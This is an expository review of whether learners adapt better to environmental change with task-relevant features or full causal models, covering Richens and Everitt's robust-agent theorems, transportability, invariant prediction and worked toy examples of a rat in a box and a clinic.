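# Task-relevant features or full causal models: what helps a learner adapt when its environment changes

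## What a learner can represent, and what can change around it

A learner acts on a representation of its surroundings, made up of the variables it tracks and the relations among them that it relies on. The learner may be an animal, a person or a computer program, and it always leaves most things out. There is disagreement about how much it should leave out when its surroundings are likely to change. It might represent only what it can control, or only what bears on its present task, or it might try to work out how everything around it causes everything else.

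In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) argue that a model made of separate causal modules should need fewer examples to adapt to a new environment or task, because only a few modules need changing. The argument for learning only what the task requires rests on the learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik's principle that someone with a particular task to solve should not solve a more general problem on the way to it. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023) restate this principle in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*. The question is whether the narrower learner adapts better, and to which changes.

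### Causes, observations and interventions

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Following the arrows never leads back to the start. The variables with arrows into X are the causal parents of X, that is, its direct causes. A full causal model covers all the variables in the environment and adds probabilities to the graph: for every variable, the chance of each of its values given the values of its parents. This conditional probability is the variable's mechanism. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

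P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Such a model can be used to predict the effects of interventions, which correlations alone cannot do. An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of merely observing it. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use the standard notation do(X = x) for an intervention and the standard method for finding its result, which is to delete the mechanism of X from the product, fix X at x, and leave every other mechanism unchanged. Forcing the umbrellas shut deletes the mechanism by which rain opens them but does not change the probability of rain.

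Observational data alone often can't determine which variables cause which. In Europe, for example, the frequency of storks is a reasonable predictor of the human birth rate. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the same observations fit a causal graph in which storks bring babies, one in which babies attract storks, and one in which economic development drives both. To identify the correct graph, a learner needs interventions, data from several environments, or further assumptions.

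The same distinctions apply to the input features of a learner that predicts a single target. Causal features influence the target, while anti-causal features are effects of it, as symptoms are effects of a disease. A spurious feature predicts the target in training through a relation that may not hold elsewhere. Most people would class the storks as a spurious feature.

### Kinds of change

Richens and Everitt distinguish domain shifts, which change the environment, from task shifts, which change the objective. A mechanism shift is a domain shift that changes how one variable responds to its causes. Researchers usually measure the damage from any of these shifts as regret, which is the expected reward an agent loses by not acting optimally.

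Schölkopf and colleagues imagine records of altitude and temperature from weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude influences temperature, and the mechanism should be nearly the same in both countries. The countries have different mixes of altitudes, so moving from one to the other is a domain shift. A model of the Austrian data that stores P(altitude) and P(temperature | altitude) therefore needs only a new P(altitude) in Switzerland. A model that stores P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature) fits the Austrian data equally well, but both of its parts are wrong in Switzerland. A change in how air cools with height would be a mechanism shift and would require a new P(temperature | altitude).

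Schölkopf and colleagues draw on cases like this to propose the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms at a time. Much of the argument for full causal models depends on this assumption about the world, which may not hold. But some assumption about what can change is unavoidable. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) adopts this one after noting that learning under arbitrary changes is impossible.

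Changes can be divided more finely in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting reward. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five components that can change: the starting state, the way the state appears to the agent, the mechanism that carries out the agent's policy, the environment's response to actions, and the reward. The paper counts a change as a shift only if the underlying rule changes. For example, if obstacles move one square at every step under a fixed rule, the agent sees them in different places, but this is not a shift because the rule stays the same.

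### From narrow to wide

A learner with the narrowest representation keeps only controllable variables, those its actions can change. A somewhat broader representation keeps task-relevant variables, those the learner must know to choose well on its current task, whether or not it can change them. A learner that predicts one target can keep only the target's causal parents, or it can keep every feature that helps the prediction, including the target's effects and features correlated with it only by coincidence. The broadest representation is the full causal model. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned this model at least approximately if it keeps its regret low across a large enough set of domain shifts.

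Every learner short of the wide end uses a state abstraction, a rule that treats different situations as the same by ignoring some of their details. The ordering from narrow to wide is rough, because the sets of details overlap but a narrower set isn't always contained in a wider one. Many controllable things are irrelevant to the task, so a learner at the narrow end may keep details that a task-relevant learner drops.

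### Controllable is not the same as useful

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information by whether the agent can change it and whether it affects reward. In the paper's example, a person opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible, startling a bird, while a plane crosses the sky. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) applies the same two distinctions to driving a car.

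| | Affects reward | Does not affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The curtain; the car's speed, position and direction | The bird; the car's music and air conditioning |
| Not controllable | The weather; surrounding vehicles | The plane; distant scenery |

Variables in the bottom row are exogenous, meaning the agent's actions cannot change them, whether or not they matter for reward. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent can often ignore this whole row, even the weather. Opening the curtain is the best action however sunny it is outside. Their formal condition is that the exogenous part evolves on its own, does not affect the controllable part, and contributes only a separate term that is added to the reward. Since no action changes that term, the best plan is the same with or without it.

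Liu and colleagues reply that a learner needs every variable that directly or indirectly influences reward. For example, a driver cannot change the weather but should drive differently in the rain. Wang and colleagues would agree, since they name wind in sailing and traffic lights in driving as things not to ignore. The two groups disagree about how often the world splits into independent pieces, and Liu and colleagues call the assumption that it does overly restrictive.

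Which row a variable belongs in also depends on how "controllable" is defined. Liu and colleagues count a variable as controllable only if the agent's last action changes it directly. Surrounding vehicles therefore belong in the bottom row, even though they yield or block in response to the driver's actions. They would belong in the row above if any influence of the agent's actions counted.

Designers of world models, learned simulators in which an agent can plan, still differ in which cells of this table they use. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses only the controllable part of the state for control. This works well against background clutter, but the paper acknowledges that the method could not capture things that interfere directly with the task, such as an object that blocks the view. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) keeps all four cells and separates them. Only the two controllable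 groups receive the agent's action, and only the two reward-relevant groups feed a reward predictor.

### An invented example: the lever, the tone, the lamp and the radio

No laboratory has run the following experiment. It is an invented case, small enough that anyone can check the arithmetic.

A rat lives in a box with a lever, a chain, a lamp and a feeder full of food. On each trial it can press the lever, pull the chain or rest. The feeder opens if the rat presses the lever while a tone sounds, and otherwise stays shut. Pulling the chain lights the lamp, which is worth no points. A timer turns the tone on in half of the trials and also runs a radio, so the radio plays exactly when the tone sounds. Food is worth 10 points, and each press or pull subtracts 1 point for effort. Without this penalty, the rat could do just as well by pressing on every trial and ignoring the tone.

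The causal graph has arrows from the timer to the tone and the radio, from the tone and the lever to the feeder, and from the chain to the lamp. In the two-by-two table, the feeder is controllable and relevant, the lamp is controllable but irrelevant, the tone is relevant but not controllable by the rat, and the radio is neither relevant nor controllable.

Now give different rats different representations, each learned as well as it can be.

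- A rat that keeps only controllable variables has no tone. Pressing seems to pay half the time for no visible reason, so it presses on every trial and earns 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 points per trial.
- A rat that keeps the task-relevant variables presses only when the tone sounds and earns 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5, the best possible. A rat that keeps the feeder's causal parents behaves identically, because both sets come to tone and lever here. (With free presses they would differ: the tone would still be a parent of the feeder, but the rat could choose well without it.)
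- A rat that keeps every predictive feature has both tone and radio, and nothing in its training separates them. Assume the bad case, in which it goes by the radio. It also earns 4.5.
- A rat with the full causal model earns 4.5 and knows about the lamp, the radio and the timer besides.

Then the box changes, in one of four ways.

- Somebody disconnects the radio from the timer, and it now plays in a random half of the trials. This is a mechanism shift, though in a variable with no bearing on food.
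- The timer comes on in only one trial out of 20, so the tone becomes rare. This is a domain shift in which no variable responds differently to its causes.
- The experimenter empties the feeder and pays the same food for a lit lamp. She makes this plain at the start by lighting the lamp once by hand and offering a pellet. The wiring is untouched, so this is a task shift.
- Somebody rewires the feeder so that the chain takes the lever's place. The tone must still sound. This is a mechanism shift in the variable that the food depends on.

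The table gives points per trial straight after each change and, where the rat has something to relearn, points per trial afterwards.

| Representation | Radio stops tracking the tone (best: 4.5) | Tone becomes rare (best: 0.45) | Lit lamp earns the food (best: 9) | Chain replaces lever (best: 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable variables only | Survives: 4, as before | −0.5; relearns to stop pressing, then 0 | Survives: 9 | −1; relearns which action pays, then 4 |
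| Task-relevant variables, or causal parents of the feeder | Survives: 4.5 | Survives: 0.45 | 0; must learn what lights the lamp, then 9 | −0.5; relearns one relation, then 4.5 |
| Every feature that predicts (going by the radio) | 2; must switch from radio to tone, then 4.5 | Survives: 0.45 | 0; must learn what lights the lamp, then 9 | −0.5; relearns one relation, then 4.5 |
| Full causal model | Survives: 4.5; corrects its entry for the radio | Survives: 0.45; corrects one frequency | Survives: 9 | −0.5; relearns one relation, then 4.5 |

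The controllable-only rat does worst in the original box, but it matches the full model when the lamp starts to earn points, because it already represented the lamp when the lamp was useless. The rare tone hurts it, because no amount of practice raises its score above 0 until it adds the tone to its representation. When the radio stops being a reliable cue, the radio rat falls to 2 points, below the 4 points of the rat that never represented either sound, so a misleading variable can do more harm than a missing one.

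The full-model rat scores at least as high as every other rat in every column, but it beats the task-relevant rat in only one. The scores also leave out the effort of acquiring the extra knowledge. Seven variables (timer, tone, radio, lever, chain, lamp, feeder) can form more than a billion different causal graphs. In a box with a hundred chains and a hundred lamps, the full-model rat would have had to learn about all of them in case one later became useful.

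The example also makes some of the rats look better by assuming that their arrows are correct. As long as the tone and radio always sound together, observation alone can't show which one the feeder depends on. Somebody has to silence one and see whether the lever still opens the feeder. A rat with a "full causal model" that drew the arrow from the radio would fail exactly as the radio rat does, and so would a task-relevant rat that had picked the wrong sound.

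### Doing well at once and adapting fast

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means performing well on data or in situations drawn from a different distribution than the training data. It requires no practice in the new conditions. Adaptation means improving after a change by using some experience of the new conditions. A learner can fail to generalise and still adapt. When the chain replaces the lever, every rat in the table fails at first. The controllable-only rat drops to −1 point per trial and the others to −0.5. They also recover differently. A rat that still connects food with the tone can try the chain during a tone and get food on the first attempt. The controllable-only rat finds that the chain works half the time, needs more trials to be sure of even that, and then settles for 4 points.

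Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate impact of a change separately from the agent's adaptation to it. Immediate impact is the difference between the last score before the change and the first score after it, before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions. Their measures of adaptation include how long the agent takes to reach a set target and how well it performs at the end of a fixed window. They trained three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid, changed one component after 250 of 400 episodes, and repeated each run five times. When stationary obstacles began to move, DQN returned close to its earlier success rate, while PPO recovered little and was affected more than by any other change. When the agent's view of the grid shifted by one square, performance dropped sharply for DQN and A2C but only slightly for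 PPO.

This experiment was small, and the algorithms differ more in how they learn than in what they represent, so it does not show whether narrow or wide learners adapt better. But it is a reason to distrust any overall ranking of learners. Anyone claiming that narrow learners adapt better has to specify what changed and how much practice the learner had after the change.

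## Proofs that robust agents must have learned a causal model

Richens and Everitt's proof is the main theoretical argument for learning a full causal model. Its assumptions about the agent, the task and the changes in the environment determine how far it supports the apparent conclusion that no agent that learns less can cope with such changes.

The idea is older than the proof. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem establishes much less than its title claims. It shows that some optimal regulator is a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial.

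Robustness might depend on knowing causes, as an invented example shows. In a clinic, 20% of patients have an infection, and fever occurs in 90% of the infected patients and 10% of the others. A doctor who sees a fever should guess infection, because 69% of feverish patients are infected. Then a new drug gives every patient a fever. If infections cause fevers, a fever now carries no information about infection, and the doctor should guess that each patient is uninfected, which is right 80% of the time. If fevers caused infections, 69% of all patients would now be infected, and she should guess infection. The old records fit both causal graphs equally well, so she can't tell from them which guess to make.

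### The task and the changes

Richens and Everitt describe a task with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with a decision and a utility added. The agent sets the decision. The utility is a number that measures how well the agent has done, and it depends on the decision and some of the environment's variables. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before it chooses. In the clinic, the doctor observes fever, her guess is the decision, and the utility depends on the guess and the infection.

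The proof models changes in the environment as local interventions, which alter a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. The rule might fix the value, add a constant to it, or swap yes and no. A rule such as "make infection depend on fever" doesn't qualify, because it presupposes part of the graph. If infections already cause fevers, the rule would create a loop. A mixture of local interventions applies one of several at random, as when a third of patients receive the fever drug. The agent may also lose access to some of its observations. The proof doesn't cover task shifts.

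Two assumptions restrict the kind of task. One is that the decision does not affect any variable in the environment that in turn affects the utility. Guessing and classification tasks meet this condition, since diagnosing a disease, for example, does not cause it. Most reinforcement-learning tasks do not, because the agent earns its reward by changing the state of the environment.

The other assumption is that the best policy depends on the distribution of the environment. Without it, an agent could be perfectly robust and know nothing. For example, if pressing had no downside, the rat in the previous section could press on every trial, and its success would not be evidence that it had learned anything.

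### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that acts optimally under every mixture of local interventions. Suppose an observer knows which variables exist and what the utility function is, and sees the agent's policy after each intervention. The observer can work out the causal graph and all its probabilities for the ancestors of the utility, which are the variables that influence it directly or through other variables.

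Theorem 2 relaxes the optimality requirement. If the agent's regret never exceeds δ, the observer can recover an approximate causal model. For small δ, the largest possible error in each of the model's probabilities is proportional to δ.

Theorem 3 proves the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can compute the best policy after any intervention, for any utility that depends on the model's variables. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. Researchers already knew the result for exact models. The paper's new claim is that the causal model is necessary.

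The first two theorems hold for "almost all" environments, meaning that an environment whose probabilities were drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have zero probability of being an exception. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences. For example, a variable might change the spread of the outcomes but leave their average exactly the same. Changing that variable would never change the best decision, so the agent's decisions could not reveal its effect.

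### Recovering the model from an agent's guesses

A small case illustrates the method of proof. An agent has to guess whether a hidden variable Y is 0 or 1. It observes nothing beforehand and earns 1 point for a correct guess. Without intervention, Y equals 1 with probability 0.2, so the agent guesses 0. An observer does not know this probability and wants to find it.

The observer now sets Y to 1 in a random share p of trials, tells the agent the value of p, and raises p gradually. At some point the agent switches its guess from 0 to 1. An optimal agent switches when the two guesses are equally good, which happens when Y equals 1 in exactly half of the trials. If θ is the natural probability that Y = 1, the switch comes at

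p + (1 − p)θ = ½, which gives θ = (½ − p) / (1 − p).

An agent that switches at p = 0.375 therefore reveals that θ = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2.

The observer then repeats the procedure while holding another variable, X, at a fixed value.

| Intervention on X | p at which the guess switches | Probability that Y = 1 without the forcing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| X set to 1 | 0.167 | 0.4 |
| X set to 0 | 0.444 | 0.1 |

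Setting X to 1 has doubled the probability that Y = 1, so X causes Y. If Y caused X instead, or if the two had no connection, the guess would still switch at 0.375. If X and Y have no common cause, the table also shows how often X = 1. The natural probability of 0.2 must then be an average of 0.4 and 0.1, weighted by how often X is 1 and how often it is 0, so X = 1 in a third of trials. The agent's guesses about Y are therefore enough to work out how often X = 1 and how X affects Y.

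The general proof works backwards from the utility in the same way. It recovers the mechanisms of the utility's direct causes, then those of their causes, and so on up the graph. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for safety researchers), argues informally that an agent that controls the utility despite disturbances must have learned how the utility's causes affect it. By the same reasoning, the agent must have learned how those causes respond to their own causes.

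### Agents that make mistakes

An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. In the example, an agent that loses at most 0.05 points per trial can switch anywhere between p = 0.34 and p = 0.41, so the observer can conclude only that the natural probability of Y = 1 lies between about 0.16 and 0.24. If the agent may lose up to 0.1 points, the range widens to about 0.11 to 0.27, so doubling the regret roughly doubles the error.

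Richens and Everitt's method misses the weakest causes first. If setting X to 1 raised the probability of an outcome only from 0.2 to 0.22, the observer could not distinguish this effect from the agent's errors. The method leaves the arrows for such weak causes out of the graph, but it never adds an arrow that isn't there.

They tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two decisions. The method found the correct causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing, so even fairly error-prone agents can reveal a causal direction. However, each environment had only one arrow to find, so the test gives little idea of how errors would build up in a large graph.

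### The necessary model depends on the task

Theorem 1 recovers only the ancestors of the utility. Suppose contaminated water causes some of the clinic's infections, and the infections cause a rash that the doctor never sees. The water is an ancestor of the utility, even if she never observes it. The fever is also an ancestor because she sees it and acts on it, even though it does not influence the infection. The rash is not an ancestor, so a doctor who is optimal under every intervention could still know nothing about rashes.

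The theorems therefore support a representation of everything that could affect success on the task if it changed. They require more than the variables that matter for the task at present, but not a full causal model. Under normal conditions, the doctor can diagnose well from the fever alone. She needs to know about the water only if she must respond correctly when somebody cleans it up.

The proof guarantees only that the agent has learned a causal model of the variables upstream of its old utility, which also limits how far the model helps with new goals. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments pushes an agent to learn a causal model, which it could then use for any other decision task in the same environment. But if the hospital starts to pay the doctor for predicting rashes, the proof doesn't guarantee that she has learned what causes them.

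### How much competence the proof assumes

The result requires an agent to be robust to a very large set of changes. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions (leave it alone, reverse it, fix it at yes, fix it at no), so ten such variables have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations before any mixing. Mixtures of these can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables. Richens and Everitt list this requirement among the limitations of their result. They expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full graph.

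The agent in their account also knows which intervention has taken place. They argue that this strengthens the result. Knowing the intervention can only make the task easier, because an agent can always ignore the information. An agent that doesn't know the intervention must therefore need at least the knowledge that an informed agent needs.

That argument is correct, but it depends on what the doctor is told. Suppose somebody tells her the new distribution instead of the intervention, namely that everyone in this ward has a fever and 20% have the infection. She can choose the best guess without knowing whether infections cause fevers or the reverse. She needs the causal model only if she has to work out the 20% figure from the fact that everyone has received a drug that causes fever.

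A learner can also do without a causal model if it can practice after the change. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases that nobody can observe directly. Treatments can cure the diseases, and after each cure the doctor finds the best policy for the new population by trial and error. An observer can recover the causal graph of the diseases from how her choices change across the populations. The doctor herself may never have known the graph, because she only had to notice whether pain relief helped.

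Richens and Everitt therefore apply their claim to agents that adapt without retraining. The proof concerns what this report calls OOD generalisation, by an agent that knows what has changed. It does not show that an agent needs a causal model to adapt by practice, which is how most animals and many machines deal with change.

An agent that does not know what has changed must also find out. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) studies a planner that already has a causal model of its environment and a set of possible interventions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting over time with incomplete information.) The planner jointly estimates the current state and which intervention has occurred, and updates both after every observation. The paper proves that the value of a plan keeps the mathematical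 form that standard planning algorithms rely on.

However, the planner may never identify the intervention. In the paper's example, a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time. The intervention may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning every tail into a head and half of the heads into tails. Both would produce the same proportion of heads, so the planner can't tell from the tosses which one occurred.

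### Actions that change the environment

The original theorems assume that an agent's decisions do not affect its environment, which excludes most of what animals and robots do. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, writes that this assumption confines the theorems to a very limited set of tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the main result holds without it. ("Mediation" means that a decision affects the utility through the environment.) They also identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the causal model and to work out optimal policies for all the other agents in the same environment.

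*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), a workshop paper by the same two researchers, sets out one version of the method in detail. It uses the example of an automatic sprinkler that earns reward when the grass is wet but is penalized for using water. The sprinkler's controller observes the month, which affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The observer again looks for the mixture of interventions at which the agent's decision switches. In a smaller worked example with two yes-or-no variables, the decision switches when the observer forces a variable to 1 in two-sevenths of trials, and the formula above then gives a natural probability of 0.3.

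This version has a considerable limitation, because the observer must know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler example, the observer must know how likely the grass is to be wet for each combination of sprinkler and rain. The method then recovers the mechanisms of the other variables. Since it assumes the agent's direct effects on the world, which are what a learner at the narrow end of the range would represent, it cannot show that the agent learned them.

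### New goals in an unchanged environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem about task shifts in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions, such as reaching one state and then another. Their example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its rules never change. A world model here means an estimate of the probability that an action in one state leads to another state.

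The agent need not be optimal. Its chance of achieving a goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal with up to n steps. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose that pulling a chain lights a lamp with some unknown probability. The agent will pull the chain 100 times, and can succeed either by lighting the lamp more than k times or by lighting it at most k times. Its first move commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent commits to the more likely one, so the value of k at which its choice switches shows roughly how often the lamp lights. More pulls make this estimate more precise.

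For a transition with a probability of 0.2, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.57 for an optimal agent that can handle only two-step goals, which is too large to be practically useful. With 101-step goals, the maximum error falls to 0.06. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate needs to handle 1,001-step goals to guarantee the same accuracy. For a rarer transition, with a probability of 0.001, the maximum error for the optimal agent with 101-step goals is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. In the paper's experiments, the average error fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the length of the longest goal the agent could handle.

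The result bears on an old dispute in robotics over whether intelligent behaviour needs an internal representation of the world. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it does not, and that the world is its own best model. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent that can pursue enough goals that take many steps contains a predictive model of its environment, even if its designers did not build one in.

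An agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its first action need not learn the transition probabilities. Even optimal behaviour places no useful limits on them, because the agent only has to pick the action most likely to lead to the goal. It can know that one lever works better than another without knowing how often either works.

Unlike Richens and Everitt's theorem, this one covers new goals in a fixed environment, so it implies nothing about what happens when somebody rewires the feeder. Its world model consists of transition probabilities, which describe what the agent's own actions lead to but not what would follow if something else altered one variable in the state, so it is not a full causal model. The model covers every state because the goals do. An agent that can light the lamp on request must know what lights it, but the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that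 is only ever asked for food.

### Which causal knowledge is enough for transfer

Learners often have data from some places and want to make predictions in one new place, so they may not need to be ready for every possible change. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the theory of transportability to determine when causal assumptions justify applying what was learned in some places to another.

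The basic tool is a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra marker pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the places. For the weather stations of Austria and Switzerland, the marker points at altitude but not at temperature, so the Austrian P(temperature | altitude) still holds in Switzerland. Guessing a station's altitude from its temperature also requires the Swiss distribution of altitudes:

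P\*(altitude | temperature) ∝ P(temperature | altitude) × P\*(altitude),

where the asterisk marks a Swiss probability. The diagram thus shows which old knowledge still holds and which new data are worth collecting. It is much less than a full causal model of the weather. Nobody has to know what causes clouds.

*Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, extends the theory to learners that compress their inputs. It calls a representation transportable if the causal assumptions and the old data together determine how the representation relates to the target in the new environment. Compression can destroy this property. In one of the paper's examples, the target depends on a set of yes-or-no features through the same mechanism in every environment, but the learner records only how many of the features are present.

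Suppose the target occurs with probability 0.9 when only the first of two features is present, and with probability 0.2 when only the second is. In the old data these two cases are equally common, so a learner that records only how many features are present predicts the target with probability 0.55 when there is one. In the new environment the first case is nine times as common as the second, and the correct probability is 0.83. The mechanism hasn't changed, and both features are true causes of the target. The learner's prediction is wrong because it didn't record which feature was present. A state abstraction that keeps only causes can therefore still fail when the environment changes.

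In invariant prediction, a learner looks for representations whose relation to the target is the same in all its training environments. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that this is the right test when no causal graph is available. They also reject the view that learners should always keep causal features and discard spurious ones.

Transportability theory does not by itself prove that a robust agent must know causes. Richens and Everitt object that the theory assumes everything the learner knows in advance takes the form of a causal graph. A neural network has other built-in tendencies, such as a preference for simple functions, and these may be good enough in practice. Their own proof avoids this assumption by considering only what the agent does. This makes the proof more general, but it requires a far larger set of changes to the environment.

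### The price of a full causal model

The number of possible graphs grows much faster than the number of variables. Two variables allow three causal graphs: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or none. Three variables allow 25, four allow 543, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Besides the right graph, a causal model needs a probability for each variable under every combination of its parents' values. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 such combinations.

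As with the storks, observation usually leaves several graphs possible. If X and Z are correlated, but not among cases with the same value of Y, the graph could be a chain from X through Y to Z, a chain in the opposite direction, or one in which Y causes both. If five variables are all directly connected to one another, observation alone leaves 120 possible graphs, one for each ordering of the variables. Extra assumptions, for instance about the shape of the random noise in each mechanism, can sometimes settle the directions, but those directions may be wrong if the assumptions are.

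Experiments can settle the rest. In 2005, Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published bounds on how many are needed. If each experiment randomises at most one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables (with N above two), and in the worst case all are necessary. If an experiment may randomise any number of variables at once, the worst case falls to about log₂N + 1. For 128 variables, that means 8 experiments instead of 127.

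The saving comes from giving each of the 128 variables a different seven-digit binary number. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them but not the other. An eighth round, with no intervention, shows which pairs have a direct connection that the randomising might have hidden.

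These bounds are too optimistic for real learners. They assume that each experiment provides enough data to detect every dependence, and that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops. They also assume that the experimenter can randomise any variable, but a rat that can pull a chain cannot reset the timer that controls the tone, and a doctor cannot randomise her patients' genes.

Richens and Everitt conclude that a learner whose data cannot identify the causal graph cannot become robust to all local interventions, whatever its architecture, because that robustness requires the graph. In the clinic, the doctor cannot learn what to guess after the fever drug arrives from old records alone, however many there are. Temperatures from a ward where infections have been cured could help, even without diagnoses, because fevers become rarer after the cure only if infections cause them.

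A learner has fewer causal graphs to consider if it models only the ancestors of its utility. If five of its ten variables are ancestors, there are 29,281 possible graphs instead of 4 × 10¹⁸. But the learner first has to answer a causal question, which is which variables are ancestors.

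## Proofs about predicting from causal features alone

A learner that only has to predict one variable can keep just that variable's causal parents, a much smaller set than the ancestors of its utility. It can ignore everything else, including features that predict the variable well. Several proofs show that this is the safest choice when other parts of the environment may change without limit. When the changes are small, it is often the worse choice, because the ignored features would still have helped.

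### Why causes make stable predictors

In the clinic from the previous section, 20% of patients have an infection. Suppose a fifth of the patients drink contaminated water, and 60% of these have the infection, compared with 10% of the rest. One doctor guesses from the water, a cause of infection, and is right for 84% of patients. Her colleague guesses from fever, an effect of infection, and is right for 90%. Then the new drug gives every patient a fever. The first doctor is still right for 84% of patients. If her colleague still guesses from fever, she guesses infection for everyone and is right for 20%.

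The drug changed the mechanism of fever but not the mechanism of infection, so P(infection | water) did not change. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) state the general principle that the distribution of a target given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variables other than the target.

Indirect causes don't offer the same protection. Old pipes may contaminate the water and so predict infection, but they stop predicting it once the town installs filters.

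### The smallest worst-case error

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) call a set of features invariant if the target has the same distribution given those features in every environment. They prove a minimax result: predicting the target's average value given an invariant set of features minimises the worst-case squared error over all environments in which the invariance holds.

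The reason is that an adversary who chooses the new environment can scramble all the other features until they carry no information about the target, while leaving the invariant features and the target unchanged. In that environment, no predictor does better than the one based on the invariant features, and its error is the same as before the scrambling. Every other predictor therefore has a worst-case error at least as high.

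The causal parents form an invariant set if three conditions hold.

- Nobody alters the target's own mechanism. A new strain that infects more of the people who drink bad water would break this condition.
- The learner observes all the parents. If vaccination prevents infection but the records omit it, a town with fewer vaccinated people will have more infections at every level of water quality.
- No hidden variable influences both the target and its parents. Suppose that people in poor housing get both contaminated water and crowded rooms, and that crowding spreads infection. Records that omit housing make the water look more dangerous than it is, so predictions go wrong after the town cleans it.

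Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data can show only that a set of features was invariant in the old environments. They assume that it will also be invariant in the new one, and they believe that no useful guarantee is possible without an assumption of this kind.

The theorem also applies to invariant sets that include effects of the target. For example, if nobody ever interferes with fevers, then water and fever together form an invariant set, and they predict infection better than water alone. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore look for the invariant set with the smallest error, whether or not it contains only causes.

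### What the guarantee costs

A small regression shows the price of ignoring a useful feature. Let

y = x + s·r + noise,

where x, r and the noise are independent and each have mean 0 and variance 1. Here x is a cause of y. The feature r merely predicts y, for instance because a hidden variable influences both, and s is the strength and direction of that relation. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, use a version of this model with several non-causal features. They train at s = 1 and test at s = 1 and s = −1.

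A learner that uses both features learns to predict x + r, and its squared error when s changes is (s − 1)² + 1. A learner that uses x alone has a squared error of s² + 1, because the contribution of r counts as noise.

| s in the new environment | Error using x and r | Error using x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

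Using all the features predicts better as long as the relation keeps more than half its strength. Below that, the causal feature alone predicts better, especially if the relation reverses. Tests on real data are needed to show whether real changes are more like a modest weakening (s = 0.75) or a full reversal (s = −1).

This example illustrates the minimax result. If a learner gives r the weight b, its error is (s − b)² + 1. If s can fall anywhere between −m and m, the worst-case error is (m + |b|)² + 1, which is smallest when b is 0. But if the learner knows that s will stay between −0.2 and 1, the best weight is 0.4, with a worst-case error of 1.36, compared with 2 for ignoring r and 2.44 for giving it full weight. The argument for using only causes therefore depends on the learner knowing little about the coming change.

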